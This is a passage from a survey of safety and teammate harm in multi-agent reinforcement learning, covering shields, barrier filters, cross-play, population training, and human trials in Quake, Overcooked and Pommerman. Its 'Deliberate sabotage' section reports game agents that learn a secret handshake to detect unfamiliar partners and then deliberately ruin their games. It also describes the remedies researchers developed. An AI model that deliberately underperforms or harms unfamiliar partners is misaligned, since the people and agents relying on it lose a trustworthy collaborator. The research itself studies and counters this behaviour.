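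The computation needed to build a single shield for all agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divide the states among several smaller shields, which agents join and leave as they move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that each smaller shield covers only part of the state space, regardless of the number of agents.

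### Control barrier functions

Robots and cars move continuously, so a filter can slow them down instead of forbidding a move. A control barrier function $h$ measures the remaining safety margin. For two round robots of radius $r$ at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, with an extra gap $\rho$, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use

$$h_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert - (2r + \rho)$$

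and require that

$$\dot h_{ij} \ge -\alpha\, h_{ij}$$

where $\dot h_{ij}$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The closer the robots are, the more slowly they may approach each other. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, robots with a margin of 1 metre may close in at up to 2 metres per second, and robots with a margin of 10 centimetres at up to 20 centimetres per second. With no margin left, they may not get any closer.

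At each step, the filter changes the policies' proposed actions as little as possible so that they meet this condition for every pair of robots and every obstacle. If actions that meet the condition always exist, robots that start with a positive margin never collide. The calculation time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots (3 pairs) to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty (190 pairs). This version also requires every robot's position and intended action.

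When braking power is limited, there may be no safe action, because a car can already be going too fast to stop by the time a safety condition takes effect. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) checks further ahead, allowing an action only if every car could still brake to a stop along its route afterwards without hitting anything.

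Xu and colleagues tested it with unsafe driving policies on a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Filter that checks braking to a standstill | 0 | 1.20 |

The collision rate includes hitting the edge of the lane and counts a crash between two cars twice. The best filter also let more cars through, partly because cars that crashed had to start again.

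Each car calculates its own action, but the guarantee assumes that every car runs the filter and broadcasts its state and route without delay. Each car is responsible for part of the gap between itself and its neighbour, so a car that ignores its part can hit one that is following the rules. Xu and colleagues left traffic with human drivers for future work.

### Removing the filter

A policy that trains with a filter may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. An unsafe proposal and its safe replacement lead to the same result, so the reward doesn't discourage the unsafe one. Gao and colleagues suggested removing Skynet's filter once the agent had basic skills, but they didn't test this, although robotics researchers have.

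In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a single simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. A policy trained with a safety filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, worse than the 51.4% for a policy that had never had a filter. Adding a reward for obeying the barrier condition during training raised success without the filter to 92.7%. A policy trained and tested with that reward but no filter reached 91.9%, so the improvement evidently came mostly from the reward. The filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training.

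Gadipudi and colleagues found an even larger failure with several agents. They trained three agents with a filter and SAC, a standard algorithm. When they removed the filter, the agents had collisions in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers' own method learns only from the actions that the filter allowed. It also copies the filter's outputs in thousands of artificial near-collisions, which the filter would otherwise have kept out of the training data. The table shows how often episodes included a collision with an obstacle or another agent after the filter was removed.

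| Training method | 3 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from allowed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Learning from allowed actions and artificial near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |

The policies trained in teams of three, and some of their caution carried over to teams of sixteen. But every teammate was a copy of the same policy, so the policies were not tested with partners they hadn't trained with.

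Xu and colleagues gave their driving policies extra training with a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed each action. Without the filter, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre before this training and 0.04 after it, and more cars reached their exits afterwards. A policy can therefore learn to be careful from a filter, but only if the filter's corrections are part of its training.

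### Unfamiliar partners and missed attacks

A hand-written rule applies equally to strangers and training partners, but it also applies when there is no danger. In the two-bomb example, a filter that forbids the risky bomb would make the agent always use the careful one, which is worth 0.24 to the team.

| Chance that the risky bomb kills the partner | Value of the risky bomb | Reward lost by forbidding it | Ally deaths prevented per exchange |
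|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.5 |

The rule costs most with a partner that always escapes, and it improves the team's results with one that dies half the time.

The policy behind the filter still depends on its training partners. Skynet's teammate in training was a copy with the same filter, so it would rarely have walked into flames. The policy therefore learned little about bombs that endanger a careless partner, even though it was penalized when a teammate died. With an unfamiliar partner, the agent has to rely on the distance rule, which doesn't account for kicked bombs or where the partner will walk.

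It is unknown how many attacks the distance rule prevents Skynet from making. In training against opponents that moved at random and never laid bombs, Skynet won less than 20% of its games, and almost all the others were draws. But those opponents used the same kind of filter to avoid blasts, which would have made them hard to kill anyway. A clearer test would switch off only the distance rule and count both enemy kills and teammate deaths, first with Skynet's usual teammate and then with one that has no filter.

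## Training with many different partners

A hand-written filter treats every teammate the same way, but a policy learned in self-play is adapted to copies of itself, which move out of its way predictably.

Suppose the agent in the two-bomb example receives the team reward and also loses 0.2 whenever its ally dies. An ally's death then subtracts 0.8 in total, so a risky bomb that kills the ally with probability $q$ is worth $0.48 - 0.8q$. The careful bomb is worth 0.24 with any partner.

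| Chance that the risky bomb kills the partner | Value of the risky bomb | Value of the careful bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the usual partner, which steps aside) | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% (a new, slower partner) | 0 | 0.24 |

The penalty is large enough to make the careful bomb the better choice with the new partner. But the agent rarely received the penalty in training, so it keeps laying the risky bomb and kills the new partner in 60% of exchanges.

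### Cross-play

Cross-play can expose this kind of failure. If $n$ agents come from separate training runs of one method, and $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the average score when agents $i$ and $j$ play together, the self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

The gap between them shows how much the team's success depends on familiar partners.

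In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents scored with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs, using ten runs per method. In one game, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each stand on a different goal. The four goals can be divided among the agents in 24 ways, and different runs can settle on different ones. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Agents that try to enter the same cell bounce back, so part of the drop may come from teammates blocking each other, but the researchers reported only the score for this game.

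In other settings the gap almost disappears. On the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup on its own side of the kitchen, self-play agents scored 500 with copies of themselves and 499 with agents from other runs. But on Forced Coordination, where each cook depends on the other, they scored 200 with copies and only 10 with agents from other runs. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that in HeMAC, a benchmark for teams whose members have different abilities, self-play agents did about as well with new teammates as agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners.

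Ways of avoiding harm that don't depend on a partner's habits should carry over best to new partners. A tank that has learned not to fire when an ally is in front of its gun can do the same with any ally, but giving way in a corridor depends on which partner usually backs out.

Cross-play would not include the slow partner in the bomb example if every training run produced quick agents. They would all dodge each other's bombs, and the gap would be close to zero. A better test includes partners trained with other methods, hand-written partners or people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants that would check this.

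### Training with a population

The usual remedy is to train with more kinds of partner. In population training, researchers first create $K$ partners and freeze their policies. They then train a new agent to maximise its average score with all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

Fictitious Co-Play, a widely used version, builds its population of partners by saving copies of the agent from early, middle and late in each of several self-play runs. For example, four runs with three copies each give twelve partners. The early copies are unskilled, so the new agent has to cope with weak partners as well as partners with unfamiliar habits.

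An agent that trains with a slow partner may still not learn to protect it, because the training objective is an average over all partners. If one partner in four is slow and dies 60% of the time beside a risky bomb, and the others die 5% of the time, the average death rate is about 19%. The careful bomb becomes better at 30%, so an agent that can't tell its partners apart will lay the risky bomb beside all of them, including the slow one. It would switch to the careful bomb only if slow partners appeared in more than 45% of games.

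Some methods choose difficult partners more often. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) ranks partners by how badly the agent scores with them and picks them in proportion to their rank. With four partners, the most difficult one appears in 40% of games. That raises the average death rate in the example to 27%, which is still too low. The agent would need a larger penalty, or a way to recognise the slow partner during play.

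The reward must also penalize an ally's death. If the agent earns reward only for kills, the risky bomb is the better choice with every partner, so training with varied partners would not teach it to hold back.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Separate self-play runs can produce very similar partners. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) trained populations of four self-play agents for a game in which two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. On average, a population covered only 2.8 of the landmarks, and in one population all four agents preferred the same one.

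MEP therefore gives partners a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's average policy $\bar\pi$. This bonus has two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{H}(\pi_k) + \text{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$$

The sum measures how random each partner is, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the partners differ from one another, so a population can get some of the bonus by acting randomly. Differences between partners may also matter little, since two cooks can take different routes while doing the same job.

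Two other methods, LIPO and CoMeDi, count partners as different if they play badly together. In a simplified form, a new partner $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$J(\pi,\pi) - \lambda\, J(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is an existing partner and $\lambda$ sets the weight on being different. LIPO trains the whole population at once. CoMeDi adds one partner at a time and compares it with the existing partner it plays best with, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes as more stable.

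This objective can still leave out partners that the agent needs to train with. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which players must go to the same corner of a grid. A population that covers all four corners scores $36 - 48\alpha$ under LIPO, where $\alpha$ is the weight on being different. A population that covers only two corners, each twice, scores $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$.

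The training population is also likely to lack slow partners, because the term $J(\pi,\pi)$ rewards every partner for playing well with its own copies. In the bomb example, the agent needs to train with partners that are less skilled, not just different in their habits. The early copies in Fictitious Co-Play are more likely to provide such partners.

### Deliberate sabotage

Rewarding low scores with other partners can also teach an agent to play badly on purpose. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe how this happens in Overcooked through a signal they call a handshake. A cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A partner from its own training run has learned to pick it up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook can tell that its partner is unfamiliar and ruins the game.

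Sabotage scores much higher than honest play under this objective. Suppose a new pair of cooks scores 200 together, and either of them would score 190 with an older partner. With $\lambda = 0.25$, honest play is worth $200 - 0.25 \times 190 = 152.5$. If the handshake lowers the new pair's score by 5 points and sabotage reduces the score with the older partner to zero, the total is $195 - 0.25 \times 0 = 195$. The objective then counts the two strategies for cooking as completely different, even though they can be almost identical.

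Researchers saw similar behavior in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained to score badly with other partners deliberately played cards that didn't fit, which ended the game early. In Pommerman, an obvious way to sabotage an unfamiliar teammate would be to kill it. The two teammates can't see each other at the start, so a handshake would have to wait until they met.

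The saboteurs are normally practice partners, and designers deploy the agent that trained with them. But that agent learns nothing about cooperation from a partner that ruins every game, and in a bombing game it might learn to avoid its allies or even attack them first.

CoMeDi's remedy, called mixed-play, makes the handshake unreliable. Some training games begin with a mixture of moves from play with a familiar partner and play with an older one. At a random moment, without notice, the rest of the game becomes ordinary self-play, and the agent earns reward for doing well from there. The full objective is

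$$J(\pi,\pi) - \lambda_{\text{XP}}\,J(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}}) + \lambda_{\text{MP}}\,J_{\text{MP}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $J_{\text{MP}}$ is the score after the switch. In the example, suppose $\lambda_{\text{MP}} = 1$ and the switch comes halfway through on average. Honest play then gains about 100 points, for a total of 252.5. An agent that keeps sabotaging after a failed handshake gains almost nothing and stays near 195, so honest play wins.

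The remedy for Hanabi, an algorithm called ADVERSITY, relies on hidden cards. It replaces the real history of a game with an imaginary one that fits everything the agent has seen but could have come from play with a familiar partner. The agent then can't reliably tell that its partner is unfamiliar. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this method doesn't work in games where everything is visible, such as their version of Overcooked.

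*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rules out sabotage more directly, by requiring each policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner. In the paper's example, a learner chooses A or B while its partner chooses C, D or E, and E loses them both a point whatever the learner does. A partner that tries only to lower the learner's score always picks E, which teaches the learner nothing. The requirement excludes E because it is never the best response. The partner can then only pick whichever of C and D doesn't suit the learner's current choice, and the learner finds that choosing A and B with equal probability guarantees an average score of 0.5.

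To enforce the rule, the algorithm gives each such partner a temporary teammate called a manipulator. The partner learns only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer the partner towards habits that expose the learner's weaknesses. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators. In their tests on several cooperative games, the algorithm prevented sabotage and produced better results than earlier methods.

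A policy can meet this requirement and still harm its teammates. The risky bomb is the best response to a quick partner, so the requirement allows an agent to lay it beside a slow one. *ROTATE* (2025) describes another way this can happen, in which a robot chef works in a kitchen with a corridor one cell wide and stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. This could be the best response to a partner that always keeps its distance, but it would block the corridor for any other partner. *ROTATE* instead requires that a teammate can do well with some partner from every situation the learning agent encounters.

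### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, creates varied partners by making parts of the game costly to enter. A partner loses reward when it comes close to a chosen state $\tilde s$, for example one in which it stands in a particular cell, so it has to find another way to do the task. The main agent plays half its games with these partners and half with copies of itself, and it doesn't know which states are blocked. Blocking an essential state, such as the one for picking up a plate, can make a partner useless, so the algorithm gradually chooses such states less often:

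$$P(\tilde s) \propto \exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the reward that partners lose when the state is blocked, and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

In the game with four goals, agents trained this way scored 957 in cross-play, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. The table shows cross-play scores in Overcooked.

| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
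|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |

In these tests, each agent's partner came from another run of the same method, so the scores depend partly on how good the partners were. State blocking also had the highest average score when Kang and colleagues paired agents with partners from other methods. They counted collisions only in a trial with people, and state blocking had the fewest collisions per delivery.

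PopGen, the system built by Teiletche and colleagues, uses a language model to invent training partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. Another model checks recordings to confirm that each program behaves as described. The researchers trained agents with four such partners, then tested them with 16 hand-written partners they had not trained with, four in each of four games. PopGen's agents had the highest average score with 14 of the 16.

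Two of the held-out partners in Overcooked serve soup but never fetch onions. Agents trained with self-play populations or Fictitious Co-Play in effect abandoned these partners, scoring 0 with each. The agents' practice partners had mostly handled onions, so the agents almost never put any in the pot, and the unfamiliar partner had no soup to serve.

| Training population | Average score with held-out partners | Score with the worst partner |
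|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| Self-play | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 |
| MEP | 34 | 2 |

PopGen reduced this failure but didn't eliminate it. Its score with the worst partner averaged 31 over five runs, but varied so widely that most of the runs must have fallen below that average. With the two partners that only serve, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each. Teiletche and colleagues measured scores and counted who did which job, but they didn't measure collisions or blocking.

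Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained six partners across many generated layouts and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training. The main agent then practised with these partners on varied layouts and learned to predict the next state of the game. In a simpler game, where two agents have to stand on the same goal, agents trained by self-play across varied layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method.

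The combined method also had the best average cross-play score on the five standard Overcooked layouts, although it had never trained on them and most of the competing methods had. Its practice partners varied less in their actions than CoMeDi's (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.30, compared with 0.43), so a higher diversity score doesn't guarantee a better teammate.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an agent that, in a cramped kitchen, tended to move away from weak partners taken from early in training. An agent in the bomb example would similarly need to be more careful around partners that react badly. The researchers measured scores and asked people how often the agent got in their way, but didn't count collisions or blocked moves, so the study doesn't show whether moving away prevented collisions.

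Harm to a stranger is harder to see in the score when the team is larger. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to teams of up to five. Its training method, N-XPlay, fills $X$ of the $N$ places in each game with cooks from a varied population and the rest with copies of the learning agent. On average, N-XPlay beat self-play in teams of two when one cook was a stranger, but in teams of five only when at least three were.

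When only one cook in a team of five is a newcomer, the four familiar cooks can do most of the cooking, so the team could score well even if they constantly blocked the newcomer. Abderezaei and colleagues reported only scores, which don't show whether this happened.

### Changing partners in Pommerman

Resnick and colleagues wanted Pommerman to encourage research on unseen teammates, and they listed random teammates and human players among its possible extensions. The best-known learning agents trained with some variety, but mostly in their opponents rather than their teammates.

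*Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Navocado, the best learning agent in that year's NeurIPS competition, was trained. Navocado's teammate changed once during the four stages of training.

| Stage | Teammate | What changed | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard rule-based agent | Default reward | The agent hid from explosions and picked up visible power-ups |
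| 2 | Standard rule-based agent | Extra reward for power-ups | It blew up wooden walls to find more |
| 3 | Another learning agent | Both teammates learned, without kicking bombs | Games became much longer and the agents escaped bombs better |
| 4 | Another learning agent | Kicking allowed | The agents attacked more, and games shortened from about 500 steps to 400 |

Navocado's population had eight learning agents and one rule-based agent. The published algorithm draws all four players in a match from this population, so a learning agent may have had several different teammates. But the learning agents all trained together, and Peng and colleagues didn't test Navocado with a teammate from outside the population or report how often it killed a teammate.

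The order of training may also have made it harder to learn to protect a teammate. The discount factor started at 0.5 and rose as learning levelled off. At 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead keeps only 0.1% of its weight, so at first an explosion had almost no effect on where the agent learned to lay bombs. Peng and colleagues found that an agent that didn't learn a basic skill early on, such as laying a bomb beside a wooden wall, couldn't learn it later. They don't say whether this also applied to keeping bombs away from a teammate.

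Huynh and colleagues first trained an agent against three rule-based opponents in turn. The first stood still, the second moved at random, and the third also laid bombs. The agent moved to the next stage when it won 55% of its games. Five copies of the trained agent then joined the three rule-based agents in a population. If a learning agent won less than 45% of its games, the system could replace it with a copy of another agent. An agent's Elo rating affected how often the others faced it.

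This varied the opponents, but the published design has no step that varies the teammate. The five learning agents also shared one ancestor, and each replacement could make them more alike. In this stage, an agent gained 1 for each dead enemy and lost 1 for dying or for a tie, with no separate deduction for a teammate's death. With this reward, adding slower teammates might not have made the agent much more careful, as in the version of the bomb example that rewards only kills. Huynh and colleagues didn't test the agent with a teammate it hadn't trained with.

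### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers would need to compare the mechanisms in one game, with the same held-out partners, to find out which ones protect an unfamiliar teammate. Pommerman would suit this well if the simulator recorded who laid and kicked each bomb.

They could train agents with six different mechanisms:

- the team reward alone
- a penalty for each dead ally
- the same penalty, divided according to difference rewards from replayed games
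- a teammate model
- an objective that values the ally's survival
- Skynet's distance rule

Each mechanism would need two versions, one trained in self-play and one trained with a varied population. Ten training runs per version would produce 120 agents.

The held-out partners should differ in ways that affect harm. Some might escape bombs quickly, some slowly, and some might panic. Others might follow the agent into corridors or kick bombs towards it. Researchers could write these partners by hand or generate them with a system like PopGen. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed a similar test for Hanabi, recommends pairing the held-out partners with each other to check how varied they are. It also suggests letting an agent see ten of its new teammate's earlier games before they play. Running the Pommerman test with and without this preview would show how much an agent's care depends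 on recognising its partner.

The main measure would be how many allies die because of the agent's actions. Bomb records would identify direct kills, and replaying games with an ordinary competent player in the agent's place would also reveal deaths the agent caused by blocking an ally's escape. Researchers need to compare mechanisms at equal win rates, because an agent can avoid killing allies by never laying a bomb. They could train agents with each mechanism at several strengths, for instance with different penalties or safety distances, and compare the versions that win equally often. They should choose those versions using a separate set of partners, so that the held-out partners remain unfamiliar. They should also compare results for each partner separately, since a weak partner lowers the win rate regardless of how the agent plays.

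The invented results below show why both kinds of partner matter.

| Mechanism | Win rate | Ally deaths per 100 games, training partner | Ally deaths per 100 games, held-out partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, self-play | 60% | 3 | 15 |
| Penalty, varied partners | 60% | 6 | 7 |
| Distance rule, self-play | 60% | 8 | 9 |

A test with training partners alone would favour the penalty with self-play, which is the most dangerous of the three for a stranger.

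Small differences would take many games to detect. If agents killed an ally in 10% of games under one mechanism and 8% under another, about 6,500 games under each mechanism would reduce the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point. The games should cover all ten training runs, because thousands of games with one agent can't show whether its method reliably produces careful teammates.

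## Human teammates in capture the flag and Overcooked

Human players are a hard test for an agent that has not trained with them, because they differ widely in skill and can change their habits during a game. They can also describe what the agent was like to play with, which simulated partners cannot do.

### Training for capture the flag

The best-known test with human teammates used Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams of two, on maps that changed from game to game. Each agent saw a low-resolution version of a player's screen and played about 450,000 five-minute games.

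For each game, the system picked one agent at random, chose three others, favouring those close to it in skill, and split the four into teams at random. Each agent therefore practised with many teammates. But weaker agents periodically copied the policies of stronger ones, and the researchers list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of the method.

Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, so each agent also had an internal reward for each of 13 game events.

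| Who acts | Events that add reward | Events that subtract reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Picks up, captures or returns a flag; tags an opponent with or without the flag | None |
| The teammate | Picks up, captures or returns a flag | None |
| An opponent | None | Picks up, captures or returns a flag; tags the agent with or without the flag |

Hitting a player with a disc tags them, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. An agent loses reward when an opponent tags it, but not when an opponent tags its teammate. The agent may still lose the reward for a flag that the teammate would have captured, but this is a weak incentive to protect the teammate. With 15 actions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a capture 20 seconds away is discounted to 5% of its value.

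When an agent copied a stronger one, it adopted that agent's reward weights and occasionally raised or lowered one by 20%. Weights that helped a team win therefore tended to spread, including any that happened to make agents protect their teammates.

During training, the reward for picking up the enemy's flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Midway through, agents often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped doing so and defended their base more. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, explain this change as a better division of labour. The change could also leave a flag carrier without an escort when it needs one. Counting how often opponents tagged carriers who were alone would help distinguish between these two interpretations.

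### Shooting a teammate in the back

The published rules allow players to tag opponents but don't mention tagging a teammate or explain what happens when a disc hits one. According to *DeepMind Lab* (2016), which describes the study's platform, the game runs on ioquake3, an open-source version of Quake III's code. *g_combat.c*, a file of Quake III combat code published by the Linux project Debian, has a setting that turns friendly fire on or off.

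When a shot hits a player, this code first adds a push in the direction of the shot:

$$\Delta v = \frac{k\,d}{200}$$

Here $d$ is the damage, capped at 200, and $k$ is a setting for the strength of the push. The code then checks whether the shooter and the target are on the same team. If they are and friendly fire is off, the target loses no health but is still pushed.

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* reports that the agents shot their own teammates in the back to give them a burst of speed. The magazine calls this a bug, but a comment in the code shows that the push from a shot is deliberate.

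Friendly fire was therefore probably off, since injuring a teammate to speed it up would have hurt the team. Jaderberg and colleagues don't give the setting. If it was off, the study can't show whether this kind of training teaches agents not to shoot their teammates. But the agents did learn a habit that would be dangerous in a game with friendly fire.

A count of hits on teammates can overstate harm, because a hit that pushes a flag carrier down a straight corridor helps the carrier, though a hit at a corner might push the carrier into a wall. Quake's own hit counter wouldn't isolate hits on teammates, even with friendly fire on. It adds 1 for hitting an enemy and subtracts 1 for hitting a teammate, so ten enemy hits and three friendly ones give the same total as seven enemy hits and no friendly ones.

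### The tournament

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments of eight people each. After two games against scripted opponents, each person played seven games in random teams of people and agents. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they couldn't communicate.

Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat teams of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of those games. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met.

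The win rates alone are weak evidence of cooperation. The researchers' rating system assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If a typical person has rating $H$ and a typical agent has rating $A$, then

$$P(\text{mixed team beats two agents}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(A-H)/400}}$$

$$P(\text{two people beat two agents}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{2(A-H)/400}}$$

If the mixed team has a 5% chance of winning, the implied rating gap is about 511 points, and a team of two people would have a chance of only 0.3%. The tournament's pattern is therefore what we would expect if the agent simply added its own skill to the team, without otherwise helping or hindering its partner. A better test would use the members' results in other teams to predict how often mixed teams should win, then compare that with how often they did. If they won less often than predicted, the partners may have been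 hindering each other.

Much of the agents' skill had little to do with teamwork. They hit their target with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, and fired at a newly visible opponent after about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. But speed explained only part of their advantage. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

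Another test removed the opponents so that shooting skill no longer mattered. Two copies of the same agent had to collect as many flags as they could on an unfamiliar map.

| Agent | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population training, with the same points | 14 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Population training, with evolved rewards | 23 |
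| The same, with a network that works at two speeds and has extra memory | 37 |

The complete agents were good at sharing the work and finding their way around, at least with copies of themselves. The test didn't include people, who might have chosen different routes.

In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The published summary gives no figures. Participants didn't know who was an agent, so the result can't simply reflect their opinion of machines. But they may have called a teammate collaborative because it captured a lot of flags. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher quoted by Smithsonian magazine, doubted that the agents were working as a team. He thought they did well because each understood the game's strategies in depth, and pointed out that they didn't communicate.

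In a separate experiment, two professional game testers practised against a pair of agents on one fixed map. After six hours they could win consistently, by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. Knowing these routes might also make the agents easier to play beside, since a human teammate could keep out of their way. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

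### Blocking people in Overcooked

Obstruction is easier to study in Overcooked's small kitchens. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game as a test of cooperation with people. They trained a model to imitate recorded human play and used it as a practice partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents that had practised with such a model. A trial with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

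An agent can fail with people because it expects them to follow a convention they don't know. Zhang and colleagues found such a convention in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks walk around a central counter. They looked at agents from separate self-play runs when each stood in the bottom left corner, holding an onion. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Either direction works if both cooks use it. A person who goes the other way will meet the agent head-on, and an agent that has only played with copies of itself may never have learned to back up.

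In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of agent with 73 people. Each person played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a practice round, participants played one game of 200 steps with each kind of agent, in random order. They then rated statements from 1 to 5, including "The agent frequently got in my way" and "The agent's behavior was frustrating".

The researchers' agent, which had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, earned the highest average score in both test kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way than the other agents. It had never trained in either test kitchen, so its advantage with people didn't depend on familiarity with the layout.

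The agent also learned to predict where its partner would move next, and its predictions for people were better than chance. These predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent's predictions are least reliable for beginners, who may also be the slowest to get out of its way.

The agent did respond to differences in skill among simulated partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot needed a single onion to start cooking and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. This avoids depending on a weak teammate, but it doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of that teammate's path.

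Kang and colleagues measured collisions per delivery in their trial with people. An agent can lower this ratio by delivering more soup, even if it collides just as often, so the number of collisions per game matters too.

### What ratings leave out

A teammate's popularity may not match how careful it is. Suppose a person plays one game with each of three agents, with these invented results.

| Agent | Soups the team delivers | Steps the person spends blocked | Blocked steps per soup |
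|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The person may well like the busy agent best because the team did well, even though it blocked them for twice as long as the cautious agent did. The busy agent also blocked them for fewer steps per soup than the cautious one. The idle agent never gets in the way, but the person has to do nearly all the work and would probably call it unhelpful. A single rating of how much people enjoyed the game can't distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues' separate question about getting in the way is better, though a person who enjoyed the game may answer it more forgivingly.

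Ratings are also more informative when people can see what harmed them. In Coins, the victim sees the agent take the coin, so it makes sense that people judged selfish agents harshly. In Overcooked, two cooks who block each other may each blame the other. In Pommerman, players often can't tell whose bomb killed them, so a person might blame an enemy for a teammate's mistake. They might also fail to notice a narrow escape and give a dangerous agent the top rating.

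Short trials are also likely to miss rare accidents. If an agent badly obstructs its partner in one game out of 20, a trial in which 73 people each play one game with it will include only about four such games. Those four people may give the agent low ratings, but this will barely change the average.

Ratings still measure frustration that collision counts miss. Two agents might block a person for the same number of steps, one while the person waits for soup to cook and the other while the person rushes to deliver it. The second agent would probably frustrate the person much more. Researchers could record when each collision happened and what the person was trying to do, then check whether those details explain the ratings.

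### What people tell each other in Pommerman

People can also avoid accidents by talking, which neither the Quake tournament nor the Overcooked trial allowed. *Pow-Wow* recorded how pairs of people used text chat while playing Pommerman against two copies of the search program HakozakiJunctions. The final data cover 80 games, 59 people and 2,513 messages. Players could send as many messages as they liked before each move, and the screen showed each bomb's timer and range.

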